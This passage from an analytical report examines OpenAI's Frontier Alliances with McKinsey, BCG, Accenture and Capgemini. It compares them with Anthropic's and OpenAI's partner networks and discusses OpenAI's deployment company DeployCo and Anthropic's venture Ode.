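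Better models and reorganisation therefore depend on each other. A company would waste its effort if it redesigned its complaints department around an unreliable agent, and it would gain little from a reliable agent if it left the department unchanged. OpenAI is right that many companies have not done the organisational work, but its statement that the limit "isn't model intelligence" is too strong.

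### Do outside partners do better than in-house teams?

Consultants' best claim to be useful is their access to company leaders. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that AI laboratories had the technical skill but lacked direct access to boards and top executives for discussions about transforming a business. His comments appeared in a Wall Street Journal report, which 赵 summarised in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*. OpenAI replied that it often talks to boards about AI strategy. Vikas Taneja, who runs BCG's partnerships, said that consultants' main advantage was in wider organisational problems such as change management.

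*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT's Project NANDA, is the best-known evidence that outside help works. It reported that AI projects with external partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, against about 33% for tools that companies built themselves. Between January and June 2025, before Frontier existed, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

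The study became famous for a different number, the 95% in the headline of Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025). The researchers reported that 60% of the organisations they studied had evaluated AI tools designed for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put a tool into use with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. By these figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% that did not succeed had never run one.

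The comparison between partners and in-house teams is weak evidence about consulting firms. The researchers used "partnerships" to mean buying tools from outside suppliers or developing tools with them, so a law firm that bought contract-review software from a start-up would count. They put projects shared between an internal team and an outside supplier in a separate hybrid category. That category is probably the closest match to a Frontier project, but they had too little data to give a success rate for it.

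The 67% figure is also uncertain. It rests on reports from interviewees who defined success in different ways. The researchers acknowledged that companies that choose partners may differ from those that build alone, for instance in technical capacity or experience of buying software, so the partnership may not have caused the better result. It is also unclear what the researchers measured. The text describes the percentages as success rates, but the table's heading describes them as shares of deployments, and the two figures in it, 66% and 33%, add up to almost 100%, as shares would.

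Challapally and colleagues blamed the failures mainly on software that did not remember feedback or adapt to a company's way of working. Project NANDA builds infrastructure for agents, so this diagnosis suits its own work. Frontier's memory is meant to fix the same fault, so the diagnosis is an argument for a better product at least as much as for better advice. The researchers also said model quality was not the main barrier, although the people they surveyed ranked concern about the quality of models' output second among five obstacles, behind unwillingness to adopt new tools.

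The study's interviews do support one of Dresser's reasons for using consultants, the relationships the firms already have. Buyers said that they received more sales pitches than they could judge and relied on suppliers and contacts they trusted. Existing vendor partnerships accounted for 20% of how leaders discovered AI products, and new integrations or partner referrals for another 15%. A recommendation from Accenture could therefore persuade a buyer to consider OpenAI, but the resulting project might still fail. The study found that tools needing extensive customisation often stalled at the pilot stage, and that some companies saved money by replacing outside agencies and expensive consultants with AI.

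Later research with better data suggests a different conclusion. Of the 44 studies of AI in companies that Castellacci reviewed, only six compared firms that developed AI with firms that bought it. In one of them, Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli used French survey data to ask whether adopters became more productive or had been more productive to begin with. Only the companies that developed their own AI still had an advantage after this check. A study of European firms by Hoffreumon and colleagues found that buying and developing AI tend to go together and reinforce each other.

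These results do not necessarily contradict the MIT study, which counted projects that reached deployment, while the French study measured productivity. A company might get a bought system running sooner but learn less from it. The French study's "buying" category also does not separate companies that used a team of consultants from those that subscribed to software. None of these studies tests whether a company does better with a consulting firm than without one.

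In McKinsey's survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because coding agents let them build it in-house. Nearly half of high performers had done so. These findings are awkward for a firm that sells outside help. Van der Veken, a McKinsey senior partner, wrote that until recently many leaders had assumed AI was beyond their own technology teams and that speed meant finding the right external partner, but that they were now asking what they needed to build the tools themselves. He added that this was no reason to give up partnerships, and that leading companies were entering them "from a position of agency".

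Instead of using consultants, a company might hire an engineer who has already done the work elsewhere. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) proposes that know-how about AI spreads when skilled people change employers. But hiring takes time, and a company with no such people may struggle to judge whom to hire. A consulting firm can supply a whole team quickly, which matters more to a company with several departments to change at once than to one that wants a single working agent.

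Yu and colleagues cite Christos Makridis's finding that employees who clearly understood their organisation's AI strategy were more likely to use AI frequently. This gives some support to the strategy advice that McKinsey and BCG sell, though a chief executive can also explain a plan to staff without hiring consultants.

### What named customers have achieved

The Spanish bank BBVA provides the clearest before-and-after figure for outside help. Its risk department had worked for months on an application to analyse credit risk when an OpenAI engineer joined the project. According to 赵, the engineer proposed a new design in which some agents check the work of others. The tool's accuracy rose from below 60% to 80%. Fran Martínez López, who leads the bank's risk transformation, credited the engineer with showing his team how to build this kind of system.

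The improvement at least halved the tool's error rate, after the bank's own team had worked on the problem for months. One result in five was still wrong, far too many for a bank to act on credit assessments without human review. BBVA did not say in the report how it measured accuracy or whether the tool had changed its lending losses or costs. The bank is also not a neutral source, because OpenAI lists it among the founding partners of DeployCo, which now supplies such engineers.

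The case supports using outside experts, but the expert was a forward deployed engineer from OpenAI, not a consultant. The bank said he contributed a better technical design, rather than the leadership alignment or change management that OpenAI had put at the centre of the alliances. If one engineer can improve a project that much, some companies may need technical knowledge before they need organisational advice.

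BBVA's broader use of ChatGPT involved more organisational change. OpenAI reports that 100,000 of the bank's employees use ChatGPT Enterprise, with more than 70% active each week, and that they save about three hours each per week. The bank trained 250 senior leaders, including its chairman and chief executive, and involved its security, legal and compliance teams from the start. OpenAI describes the adoption as led by employees. This is good evidence that preparation inside a company matters. But ChatGPT Enterprise helps individual workers, and a customer can save many hours this way without putting an agent in charge of any process.

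HP has used Frontier itself for longer than most customers. It began an evaluation with OpenAI in February 2026, piloting agents and testing security and connections to its own systems. According to *HP in Frontier partnership with OpenAI* (Gibson, 2026), the wider partnership HP signed in June was to cover customer service, software development and analysis of data from customers' devices. HP and OpenAI were to develop these uses together, and they named no consulting firm. They gave no figures for time saved, cost or quality, and Dresser described measurable impact as still to come.

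In April Dresser listed State Farm, the American insurer, with Oracle and Uber as companies using Frontier to build and manage agents across their business. She gave no results for any of the three. The State Farm example shows that OpenAI has attracted a large customer in a regulated industry, but not what the agents have achieved or who installed them.

As of early December 2026, no measured results can be found from a Frontier project that McKinsey, BCG, Accenture or Capgemini carried out for a named client. The firms have announced services instead. In July, for example, Accenture expanded its partnership with OpenAI in Japan, offering to rebuild clients' processes, departmental roles and organisation around agents and then run and improve the rebuilt operations, according to クラウド Watch's *アクセンチュア、OpenAIとの国内における協業を拡充、AIエージェントを軸とした業務モデルの実現を支援* (2026). This is the full service that OpenAI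 promised in February.

The lack of published results does not mean the projects have failed. Only nine months have passed since the firms signed up, and few clients could buy Frontier at first. HP took about four months to move from evaluation to a wider agreement. In the MIT study, large companies took nine months or more to go from pilot to full implementation. Clients may also prefer to keep their results from competitors. Even so, consulting firms usually publicise their successes, and a strong early result would have helped all five companies make sales.

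Benaich recommends comparing a deployment with the previous way of working on the quality of completed tasks, elapsed time, human review, errors and full operating cost. To test the case for the alliances, a client would also need to count the consultants' fees and compare the project with a similar one that its own staff carried out. None of the published cases comes close to reporting all of this.

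### Would better models reduce the need for consultants?

Some of the work that slows companies down today may soon need far fewer people. In the case of the shop that charged a customer twice, engineers had to build an interface to an old billing system, and a coding agent can now write much of that code. McKinsey's respondents who built software instead of buying it already relied on such agents. More capable models can also handle inconsistent records better, so a client might not have to clean up as much of its data before an agent becomes useful.

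Large companies often run on processes that nobody fully understands, and mapping them is slow and expensive. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, thinks capable agents might find their own way to the outcome a business wants without that mapping. If so, companies would have less need for the process redesign that consultants sell. Fortune objected that he underestimated how many processes in large companies exist because of regulation. An agent that found a quicker route to a loan decision might skip a check that the bank's regulator requires.

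Permissions also remain a problem when the model is good. The shop might raise its limit for automatic refunds from $100 to $500 if the agent were more accurate, but a person, not Frontier, would still have to choose the new limit and answer for the losses if it proved too high.

Better models may even create more organisational work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, the largest effects come when companies redefine jobs around longer chains of automated steps, which changes the skills each job needs and the wages it pays. An agent that only drafts replies to complaints affects one team, but if it also pays refunds and corrects the accounts, it affects customer service, finance and audit, whose managers have to agree on who supervises it. Negotiating such changes is closer to the traditional work of McKinsey and BCG than to systems integration.

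But a company may not want outsiders to make these decisions. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on small and medium-sized companies, recommends buying models, connectors and monitoring tools, and using integrators where they help, while keeping control of "process intelligence". This includes what counts as a properly resolved case, when to block a payment and how employees should step in. The paper warns that outsourcing such decisions makes a company dependent on its supplier and weakens its own learning. Large companies have more departments to coordinate and may get more from an outside organiser, but they too need staff who understand the rules well enough to change them after the consultants leave.

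## Do the alliances give OpenAI an advantage over Anthropic?

A company that hires McKinsey to decide where to use agents will probably also ask whose agents to buy. The four firms can therefore influence the choice between OpenAI and Anthropic, even if they do little to speed up the project that follows. Kahn described Frontier as part of OpenAI's effort to take momentum in the business market from Anthropic, and said the alliances would have McKinsey and BCG promote it to their clients' top executives.

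Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran told the trade publication Channel Dive that OpenAI had begun to see large AI projects as changes to a client's business model. He said the big consulting companies are the ones that understand such changes.

Training could strengthen OpenAI's position further. A consultant who has built several agents on Frontier knows its faults, has code to reuse and can show the next client a working example. That makes it quicker and safer to propose Frontier again than an unfamiliar product. According to Futurum's *How Anthropic and OpenAI are Building Everywhere Ecosystems* (2026), the technology industry has long shown that an entrenched ecosystem of firms and products around a supplier can outweigh a better product. Confident consultants are also scarce. Channel Dive reported that fewer than a fifth of the partner firms surveyed by the research company Omdia felt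 ready to succeed in AI.

OpenAI has started to collect customer references from these firms. When BCG (2026) announced on 27 July that it had reached the top tier of OpenAI's partner programme, it described recent work for a global bank, a maker of computers and printers, and a life sciences company. BCG did not name the three clients, though the printer maker may be HP, and it gave no figures for the results. OpenAI had already quoted the chief executive of Agilent, which makes laboratory instruments, on a joint project with BCG.

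This would add up to a large advantage if the consultants worked only with OpenAI. All four firms also work with its rivals.

### The four firms' deals with Anthropic and Google

BCG has worked with Anthropic since 2023. On 14 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) announced that BCG would advise clients on Claude 2, Anthropic's current model at the time, help them deploy it and use Claude in its own teams. On 22 April 2026, two months after joining the Frontier Alliances, BCG expanded a partnership with Google Cloud. The stated aim was to move companies past the "pilot phase", much as OpenAI had put it in February. Google Cloud (2026) promised to send its forward deployed engineers to BCG's most difficult client projects and to give BCG early access to new Gemini models.

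McKinsey went further with Google, launching the McKinsey Google Transformation Group with the company in April 2026. The group offers joint teams, co-funded assessments, and what McKinsey called "outcome-based models", which link commercial terms to results. McKinsey also gets early access to Gemini models and uses Google's agent platform, Gemini Enterprise, for its internal knowledge system.

Google has published more detailed customer examples from this work than OpenAI has from the Frontier Alliances. Colgate-Palmolive said a pilot with BCG and Google produced video advertisements four to six times faster, and the Bank of East Asia reported an efficiency gain of more than 70% in converting old code and tracing where data came from. McKinsey expects its project with Google at Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, to add more than $360 million to earnings before interest, tax,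 depreciation and amortisation by 2027. The companies selected these examples themselves, and the Indosat figure is a forecast. Still, BCG and McKinsey partners have more figures to show new clients for Google than for Frontier.

Accenture made deals with both OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2025. It formed a joint business group with Anthropic, agreed to train 30,000 of its staff on Claude and planned AI tools for regulated industries, according to Channel Dive. Capgemini has promised to have 20,000 staff certified on Claude, according to Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work*.

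Accenture's work with Anthropic now goes beyond selling and installation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead independent testing of Anthropic's models and safeguards. The evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, several times what either OpenAI or Anthropic first set aside for its whole partner programme.

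The consulting firms' deals with Google and Anthropic reduce the value of what OpenAI offered in February. Engineers from both OpenAI and Google work beside BCG's consultants. McKinsey gets advance information about OpenAI's products and early use of Google's Gemini. Accenture receives OpenAI's product plans while its evaluators watch Anthropic train new models, so both suppliers have to trust it to keep the evaluators apart from the staff who see OpenAI's plans. Accenture also has a conflict of interest because it will evaluate models that it earns money from installing.

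Anthropic's own statements only partly support reports that both McKinsey and BCG belong to its partner programme. They confirm its 2023 collaboration with BCG. *The Claude Partner Network Explained* (Drazdou, 2026) lists BCG, but not McKinsey, among the programme's consulting partners as of 10 July. Anthropic's *Service partners* directory included neither firm in June, but it also left out Accenture, which was certainly a partner, so absence from it proves little.

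McKinsey has a connection with Anthropic, which an older McKinsey article counted among 19 companies in what it called an open ecosystem for generative AI. McKinsey's *Forming alliances for impact in the age of generative AI* names OpenAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft and AWS, along with unnamed "other companies", but not Anthropic. Neither source shows that McKinsey belongs to Anthropic's programme. Of the four firms in the Frontier Alliances, McKinsey has the weakest documented tie to Anthropic.

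### Anthropic's consulting network

Anthropic was working with several of the largest integrators before OpenAI announced the alliances. It formed partnerships with Deloitte and Cognizant during 2025 and with Accenture that December. In February 2026 Infosys, an Indian technology services company, built Claude into its platform for agents.

Anthropic brought these relationships into a formal programme, the Claude Partner Network, on 12 March 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The Next Web's *Anthropic commits $100M to Claude Partner Network* (2026) described the purpose as making Claude the default AI platform for the world's largest enterprises. Anthropic initially committed $100 million, a significant part of which, according to CRN's *Claude Maker Anthropic’s Channel Strategy Takes Shape*, goes directly to partners for training, marketing and help getting customers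 started. Partners also receive the sales guides that Anthropic's own staff use. Anthropic planned to expand its partner-facing team fivefold and to include engineers who could join partners on live customer deals.

On 3 June Anthropic introduced tiers in its Claude Partner Network that rank consulting firms by their number of certified staff, customers in production and customers who endorse their work in a published story. The same thresholds apply to a ten-person start-up and a global consultancy. Anthropic reported in *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) that more than 40,000 firms had applied to join the network since March and more than 10,000 consultants had earned a certificate. Customers can look up each firm's tier, certified staff and deployments in a public directory.

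Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest exporter of software services, formed an alliance with Anthropic on 11 June, according to Reuters' *India’s TCS partners with Anthropic to drive enterprise AI scaling* (2026). By the time Anthropic was preparing its 1 October tier review, the network had grown to more than 36,000 certified consultants at over 1,300 organisations.

### OpenAI's wider partner network

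OpenAI opened its own programme to other firms three months after Anthropic did. On 14 June, OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Partner Network with $150 million and a target of 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year. That is $500 per consultant if the whole sum goes to training. In *OpenAI's New Partner Network*, Haranas (2026) reported that Colleen Kapase, who runs the programme, said the money would also cover marketing and part of partners' project delivery costs. Both companies hired people who had built such networks before. Kapase had led partner programmes at Google Cloud, and Steve Corfield, who leads Anthropic's partnerships, came from Salesforce.

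The programme started on 15 July. The first members included Accenture, BCG and McKinsey from the Frontier Alliances, as well as Bain, PwC and a firm called Eliza. Channel Dive's partial list of members did not include Capgemini. OpenAI added a deal with IBM in August.

Partners can earn specialisations in Codex, cybersecurity and agents, and Kapase said that earning one is the first criterion for moving up a tier. Top-tier firms can also send staff to OpenAI's headquarters for a pilot scheme called Forward Deployed Experts, in which OpenAI's engineers teach them to handle complex installations. Kapase wants the graduates to work "as an extension of our team". If the scheme grows, it could relieve OpenAI's shortage of engineers more directly than the general certificates.

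| | Claude Partner Network (Anthropic) | OpenAI Partner Network |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 March 2026, with tiers from 3 June | Announced 14 June 2026, live 15 July |
| Initial money | $100 million | $150 million |
| Basis for tiers | Certified staff, customers in production, published customer stories | Sales, technical ability, joint selling, deployment experience |
| Lowest full tier | Select: 10 certified staff, 2 customers, 1 story | Select: no numbers in the launch announcement |
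| Middle tier | Preferred: 100 certified staff, 15 customers, 3 stories | Advanced: no numbers in the launch announcement |
| Top tier | Global Premier: 1,000 certified staff, 100 customers in at least three regions, 15 stories, and a joint business plan | Elite: no numbers in the launch announcement |
| Certification | More than 36,000 people before October 2026 | Target of 300,000 people by the end of 2026 |
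| Firms from the Frontier Alliances | Accenture, BCG and Capgemini, on Drazdou's list | Accenture, BCG and McKinsey, at launch |
| Some other members | Bain, Cognizant, Deloitte, Infosys, KPMG, PwC, TCS | Bain, Eliza, PwC |

OpenAI committed more money and set a much higher target, while Anthropic started earlier and published more about what its partners had done. The two networks share so many members that neither company can use its own to keep the other out.

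An early alliance with OpenAI has not kept Bain or PwC from working with Anthropic. Bain was OpenAI's first consulting ally, in 2023, and in June 2026 its head of digital practices said the firm was proud to build on that partnership. Ten weeks later Bain joined the top tier of Anthropic's network, having given Claude to all 19,000 of its employees. Bain (2026) called this part of a strategy of "partnering across the leading AI ecosystems". PwC, the first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, is introducing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to its staff, starting in the United States, and has promised to have 30,000 people certified on Claude.

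### Staff with access, certified staff and clients in production

The largest numbers in these announcements are for employees being given access to a model. Anthropic reported that Deloitte was making Claude available to 470,000 people, that Cognizant had given it to about 350,000 and that KPMG was introducing it across a workforce of more than 276,000. Access alone does not prepare these employees, or Accenture's ChatGPT Enterprise users, to install agents for clients.

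Far fewer people will be certified than have access to Claude. Deloitte and KPMG have each promised to certify 15,000 people and Cognizant 10,000, which is between 3% and 5% of the staff with access. Anthropic's certificates require a supervised exam with an identity check, and a holder counts towards a firm's tier only if they have used Claude in the past 90 days. At EPAM, a software engineering company, more than 20,000 people had trained with Anthropic but only about 1,600 held a certificate, according to CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives*.

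Certification pledges also far exceed results. The ten large firms that Anthropic listed had pledged a total of 200,000 certified staff, more than five times the number of consultants certified across all firms by then. Accenture pledged 50,000 of these and Capgemini 20,000. If these two integrators in the Frontier Alliances meet their pledges, together they will have almost twice as many Claude specialists as the entire network had in the autumn. OpenAI's target of 300,000 is also a plan, and the company did not say in its June announcement how many people were already certified.

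The number of clients in production matters most and is the hardest to establish. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given a total for its network. A firm's tier in Anthropic's network is an uncertain guide to that number. The top tier requires 100 such clients, but Anthropic announced Bain's place in it on 25 August, between scheduled promotion dates. Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026) mentions the requirement for 1,000 certified staff and describes work with clients in several industries, but does not say how many were in production.

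Customer counts also don't measure how much each customer uses the agents. A bank with one Claude agent that sorts emails could count as a customer in production, and so could a bank that uses Claude throughout its lending business. The amount of work the agents do would be a better measure for comparing suppliers, but neither programme publishes it.

### What makes a consultant recommend one supplier?

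A consulting firm can earn its fees with either supplier's technology, so a supplier that wants to influence the firm's advice has to offer something more. The partner funds are too small to have much influence on large firms. If Anthropic divided its $100 million equally among the 1,300 organisations with certified staff, each would get about $77,000. That is trivial for Accenture, which has nearly 700,000 employees, though it could matter a great deal to a consultancy with fifteen people.

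Commissions could have more effect on a large firm, because the supplier would pay them on every sale and the total could grow with the client's use of the model. AI companies have made such arrangements with consultants before. In 2024 The Logic, a Canadian business publication, asked McKinsey and Accenture how they would share revenue with Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. McKinsey declined to disclose its share, and Accenture had not yet set one. The terms of the Frontier Alliances are private too, so a client that wants to know about commissions has to ask its adviser before signing a contract.

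The rules for reaching a higher tier give firms a less obvious incentive to favour one company's products. OpenAI counts sales and joint selling towards a firm's tier, so a firm can move up by bringing it more business. Anthropic rewards new business separately, through referral rewards and "deal protection", which in partner programmes usually means that a firm keeps its claim to a sale it has registered. Neither affects the firm's tier. Anthropic's rule is better for clients, but firms still have an incentive to favour Claude. If a firm has 97 customers using Claude in production and needs 100 for the top tier, it has a reason to recommend Claude to the next three clients, whichever product suits them. Anthropic also plans to pay for deployments that clearly improve a customer's results, which would reward good work only if it uses Claude.

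Certification affects a consultancy's advice because the advice depends partly on which specialists are available. An Accenture office with forty Claude specialists and five Frontier specialists, who may be busy, will find it easier to propose Claude. Across the whole firm this effect largely cancels out, because Accenture is training large numbers of people on both. It matters more in a smaller firm that can afford only one practice, or in a country where one supplier trained people first.

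Clients often make much of the choice between OpenAI and Anthropic before the consultant arrives. Justin Copie runs Innovative Solutions, which installs Amazon's cloud services and was considering OpenAI's programme in July. In *OpenAI’s Inaugural Partner Network Is Officially Live; What Partners Need To Know* (Haranas, 2026), he described his firm as fully committed to AWS but "model-agnostic", choosing a model for each use. He was drawn to OpenAI because its models and Codex had become available on Amazon's platform. OpenAI's agreement with Amazon may have done more to attract firms like his than any training programme.

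How long a recommendation lasts depends on how hard it is to switch. Replacing only the model can be quick. In March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief commercial officer told a court that a partner with a contract at the US Food and Drug Administration had "immediately switched" to a competing model, CRN reported. Anthropic had reason to choose a striking case, because it was trying to show the court how badly the dispute was hurting it. Still, the case shows that an integrator can replace Claude at short notice when a client's position requires it.

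Replacing Frontier would take longer, because a company would also have to rebuild what its agents had accumulated there and check that they still handled difficult cases correctly. Consultants therefore have most influence over companies that have not yet chosen a platform. A company that chooses Frontier can still use a rival's models to some extent, since Frontier can manage agents from other suppliers. A consultant could recommend Frontier for supervision and Claude for writing software, and earn credit in both partner programmes.

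Consulting firms have their own reasons not to commit to one supplier. A firm known for always recommending OpenAI would be less useful to a board that wants independent advice, and would have little to sell to a client that had already chosen Claude. Ben Ellencweig, who leads McKinsey's AI alliances, told The Logic that there was "no shortage of proposals to collaborate". A firm with many such proposals can ask each supplier for engineers, early access and training money without giving any of them exclusive support.

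The alliances have probably done more to protect OpenAI's place on consultants' shortlists than to put it ahead of Anthropic. Without them, OpenAI would have faced integrators with tens of thousands of Claude specialists and few people who knew Frontier. Alex Smith of Futurum made a similar point in June, telling Channel Dive that OpenAI needed to "shore up" its partner network to win outright. OpenAI has its best chance of a real lead over Anthropic at McKinsey, because the firm has a public alliance with OpenAI and no confirmed place in Anthropic's programme. Even there, OpenAI has to compete with Google, which shares the cost of a client's first assessment.

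## Are the consulting firms helping to build their own competitor?

When OpenAI announced the Frontier Alliances in February, Denise Dresser told Reuters that the company did not want a business model "where we are doing the work" and that she expected clients to become self-sufficient. On 11 May 2026, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo), which sends engineers into customers' organisations to build AI systems for them. McKinsey and Capgemini were among its investors.

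Dresser is unlikely to have meant that OpenAI would do no work for clients, since it had just promised to send its own engineers to work beside the consultants. An engineer who builds a system with the client's staff, teaches them to maintain it and then leaves would fit her description. But DeployCo needs a steady supply of projects to give its outside investors the return they expect, and it loses a source of income when a customer succeeds by Dresser's standard and no longer needs help.

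### Who owns DeployCo, and on what terms

OpenAI owns most of DeployCo and controls it (OpenAI, 2026). DeployCo is a separate unit with its own pace and way of working, but OpenAI promised customers the same experience whether they deal with DeployCo, OpenAI or both. DeployCo's engineers stay in contact with OpenAI's researchers and can design systems around abilities that OpenAI's models do not have yet.

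DeployCo started with more than $4 billion and 19 partners. TPG, an American private equity firm, leads the group, together with Advent, Brookfield and Bain Capital, an investment firm separate from the consultancy Bain & Company. Private equity firms buy companies to make them more profitable and resell them, so they own many potential DeployCo customers. By OpenAI's count, DeployCo's investors and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses.

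Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* put DeployCo's value before the new investment at $10 billion. If all $4 billion of that investment had bought ordinary shares, the investors would own about 29% of the company. But the terms look more like a loan, because Axios reports that the investors have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a cap on their profits. OpenAI mentioned neither in its announcement.

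Axios did not give the level of the cap or say whether 17.5% is a yearly rate. If it is, a $100 million stake would grow to at least $224 million in five years. If it applies only once, the minimum would be $117.5 million. OpenAI may have accepted these terms because a services business with no track record is a risky investment, or because it wanted the investors' companies as customers.

### What its engineers do

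DeployCo got much of its staff by acquiring other firms. At the launch, OpenAI agreed to acquire Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, whose clients included the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. In July DeployCo agreed to buy Northslope, another firm that builds AI systems for companies, for an undisclosed price. Dina (2026) wrote in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* that OpenAI "wants the work that once belonged to consultants", and reported that the purchase would add hundreds of engineers but still needed regulators' approval.

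A typical DeployCo project begins with a diagnosis of where AI could create the most value. The customer's leaders and operating teams then help choose a few workflows to start with. The engineers work inside the organisation to design, build and test a system for these workflows. They connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, software and controls, and put the system into production. At the online shop that charged a customer twice, the diagnosis might identify billing complaints. The engineers would then link the order and payment records, build in the refund limit and test the agent on old cases before using it on live ones.

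The most recent detailed account of DeployCo's size is a Wall Street Journal report, summarised by 赵, from after the Northslope deal. It put the number of engineers in the hundreds and said that some of OpenAI's engineers would join them on loan. DeployCo was still choosing its first clients, giving priority to companies that had long worked with OpenAI. Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's internal team of forward deployed engineers, said that one to five of them usually join a client's team, for anything from a few months to several years.

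As of early December 2026, no exact headcount, client list or results are available for DeployCo. If "hundreds" means 500 engineers, teams of the size Jarvis described could serve 100 to 500 clients at once. Accenture has about 814,000 employees and more than 9,000 clients.

### Why McKinsey and Capgemini might want a stake

OpenAI named three consulting firms as investors: McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company. It did not name BCG or Accenture. It identified only 15 of the 19 partners, so BCG and Accenture could be among the other four, though OpenAI would have had little reason to leave out such well-known firms. *BBVA’s Founding Partnership in the OpenAI Deployment Company* (2026), by Cleary Gottlieb, the bank's legal adviser on the investment, gives the same names. No public explanation from BCG or Accenture can be found. OpenAI said that DeployCo would work alongside its Frontier Alliance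 partners, and did not limit this to those that had invested.

Bain has been the most specific about what it gets. TechInformed reported that Bain's private equity clients and the companies they own receive priority access to joint projects by Bain and DeployCo. Advising private equity firms is a large business for Bain, so the arrangement gives it something to offer them that its competitors lack. McKinsey and Capgemini do not appear to have made comparable statements.

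Axios offered two interpretations of the firms' decision. The generous one is that they will understand OpenAI's abilities and plans better and can pass this knowledge on to their clients. The cynical one is that OpenAI persuaded them to pay for their own "disintermediation", or removal as middlemen.

A consulting firm could defend its investment by saying that DeployCo did not depend on its money. Private equity firms led the funding, and OpenAI would probably have launched the business without McKinsey or Capgemini. A firm that stayed out would face the same competitor and know less about it. A firm that invested might learn which kinds of agents work in practice and which jobs DeployCo leaves to others, and could use that knowledge to train its own staff. If the guaranteed return extends to the consulting firms, they also risk little.

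DeployCo might create work for the consulting firms. In Accenture's *Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Julie Sweet said that at least half of the company's advanced AI projects lead to a project on the client's data. A DeployCo team of three that puts one agent into production could find that the client's data needs similar work but lack the people to do it.

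The stake offers poor protection, however, because if DeployCo took a serious share of consulting work, McKinsey's lost fees could keep rising after its profit from the investment had reached the cap. It is also unclear what an investor learns that the other alliance firms do not, since OpenAI promised all four firms advance information about its products.

The argument that the firms are paying for their own replacement depends largely on who reaches the client first. A diagnosis may be a small contract, but the firm that does it is well placed to win the larger ones that follow. DeployCo now offers diagnoses too, and a private equity owner can bring it into a company without waiting for McKinsey to recommend it. OpenAI can also afford to charge little for its engineers' time, because it earns money from the models the client keeps using. The return promised to DeployCo's investors limits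 how far it can cut prices, but a consulting firm has no comparable second income unless a supplier pays it commission.

OpenAI also said that its partners' experience would help it "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take them to more organisations. A consultant who shows DeployCo's engineers how an insurer handles disputed claims may therefore find OpenAI offering the same method to other insurers without the consultant. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, has similarly warned business leaders that AI laboratories absorb their customers' data and know-how and will eventually compete with them, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Palantir sells its own engineers and software as protection against this, so Karp has a commercial reason to give this warning.

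McKinsey and Capgemini were probably right to invest, because refusing would not have stopped DeployCo. Their money is also worth less to OpenAI than the industry knowledge its engineers can gain on joint projects. BCG and Accenture provide that knowledge too, but without a stake they would get no share of DeployCo's profits if it later competed with them.

### Which tasks overlap

Much of what DeployCo offers matches the work that OpenAI gave the four firms in February.

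| Task | Alliance firms that do it | DeployCo's part |
|---|---|---|
| Finding where agents would be most useful | McKinsey, BCG, Accenture | Does it at the start of each project |
| Redesigning workflows | McKinsey, BCG, Accenture | Does it for a few chosen workflows |
| Connecting models to data and software | Accenture, Capgemini | Does it |
| Building, testing and releasing agents | All four, through their technical units | Does it |
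| Preparing staff and managers across the company | McKinsey, BCG, Accenture | Shares it with alliance partners and private equity owners |
| Modernising all of a company's data systems | Accenture, Capgemini | Not part of the typical project |
| Running the systems for years afterwards | Accenture | Not part of the typical project |
| Comparing OpenAI with other suppliers | All four | None announced |

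DeployCo and the consulting firms overlap almost completely on projects that put one or two agents into production. HP and OpenAI named no consulting firm for HP's expansion of Frontier, which suggests that a large customer can manage such a project without one. The firms face less competition from DeployCo for work that needs hundreds of people or lasts for years. In its last fiscal year, Accenture earned $37.3 billion from managed services, in which it runs a client's systems or departments under a long contract, and $36.9 billion from consulting. About half of its revenue comes from work that DeployCo has not said it will do.

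DeployCo is also badly placed to give independent advice, because it builds on OpenAI's models and OpenAI earns more when customers use them more. Sweet said in June that Accenture was expanding a practice that helps clients control their token spending, partly by choosing a suitable model for each problem. Some clients were spending heavily and struggling to see a return. A DeployCo engineer could do the same analysis, but a client might reasonably doubt a recommendation from OpenAI's subsidiary to use a cheaper model from another company. Accenture also offers services for open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves.

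DeployCo may threaten the consulting firms most in AI work, on which they have staked their growth. Large companies can start only so many important AI projects each year, and Sweet told analysts that clients were shifting their budgets because of AI but not increasing them. If that continues, money that a client pays DeployCo will often be money it would otherwise have paid another firm.

### Anthropic's venture, Ode

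Anthropic had also announced a separate services company a week earlier, on 4 May, with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. The company, now called Ode, is part of a $1.5 billion joint venture. Citing an August report in the Wall Street Journal, Parekh wrote that Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman were committing about $300 million each, and that Apollo and General Atlantic were also backers. Ode had about 160 senior engineers. Like DeployCo, it got its first large group of staff through an acquisition, buying a start-up called Fractional AI.

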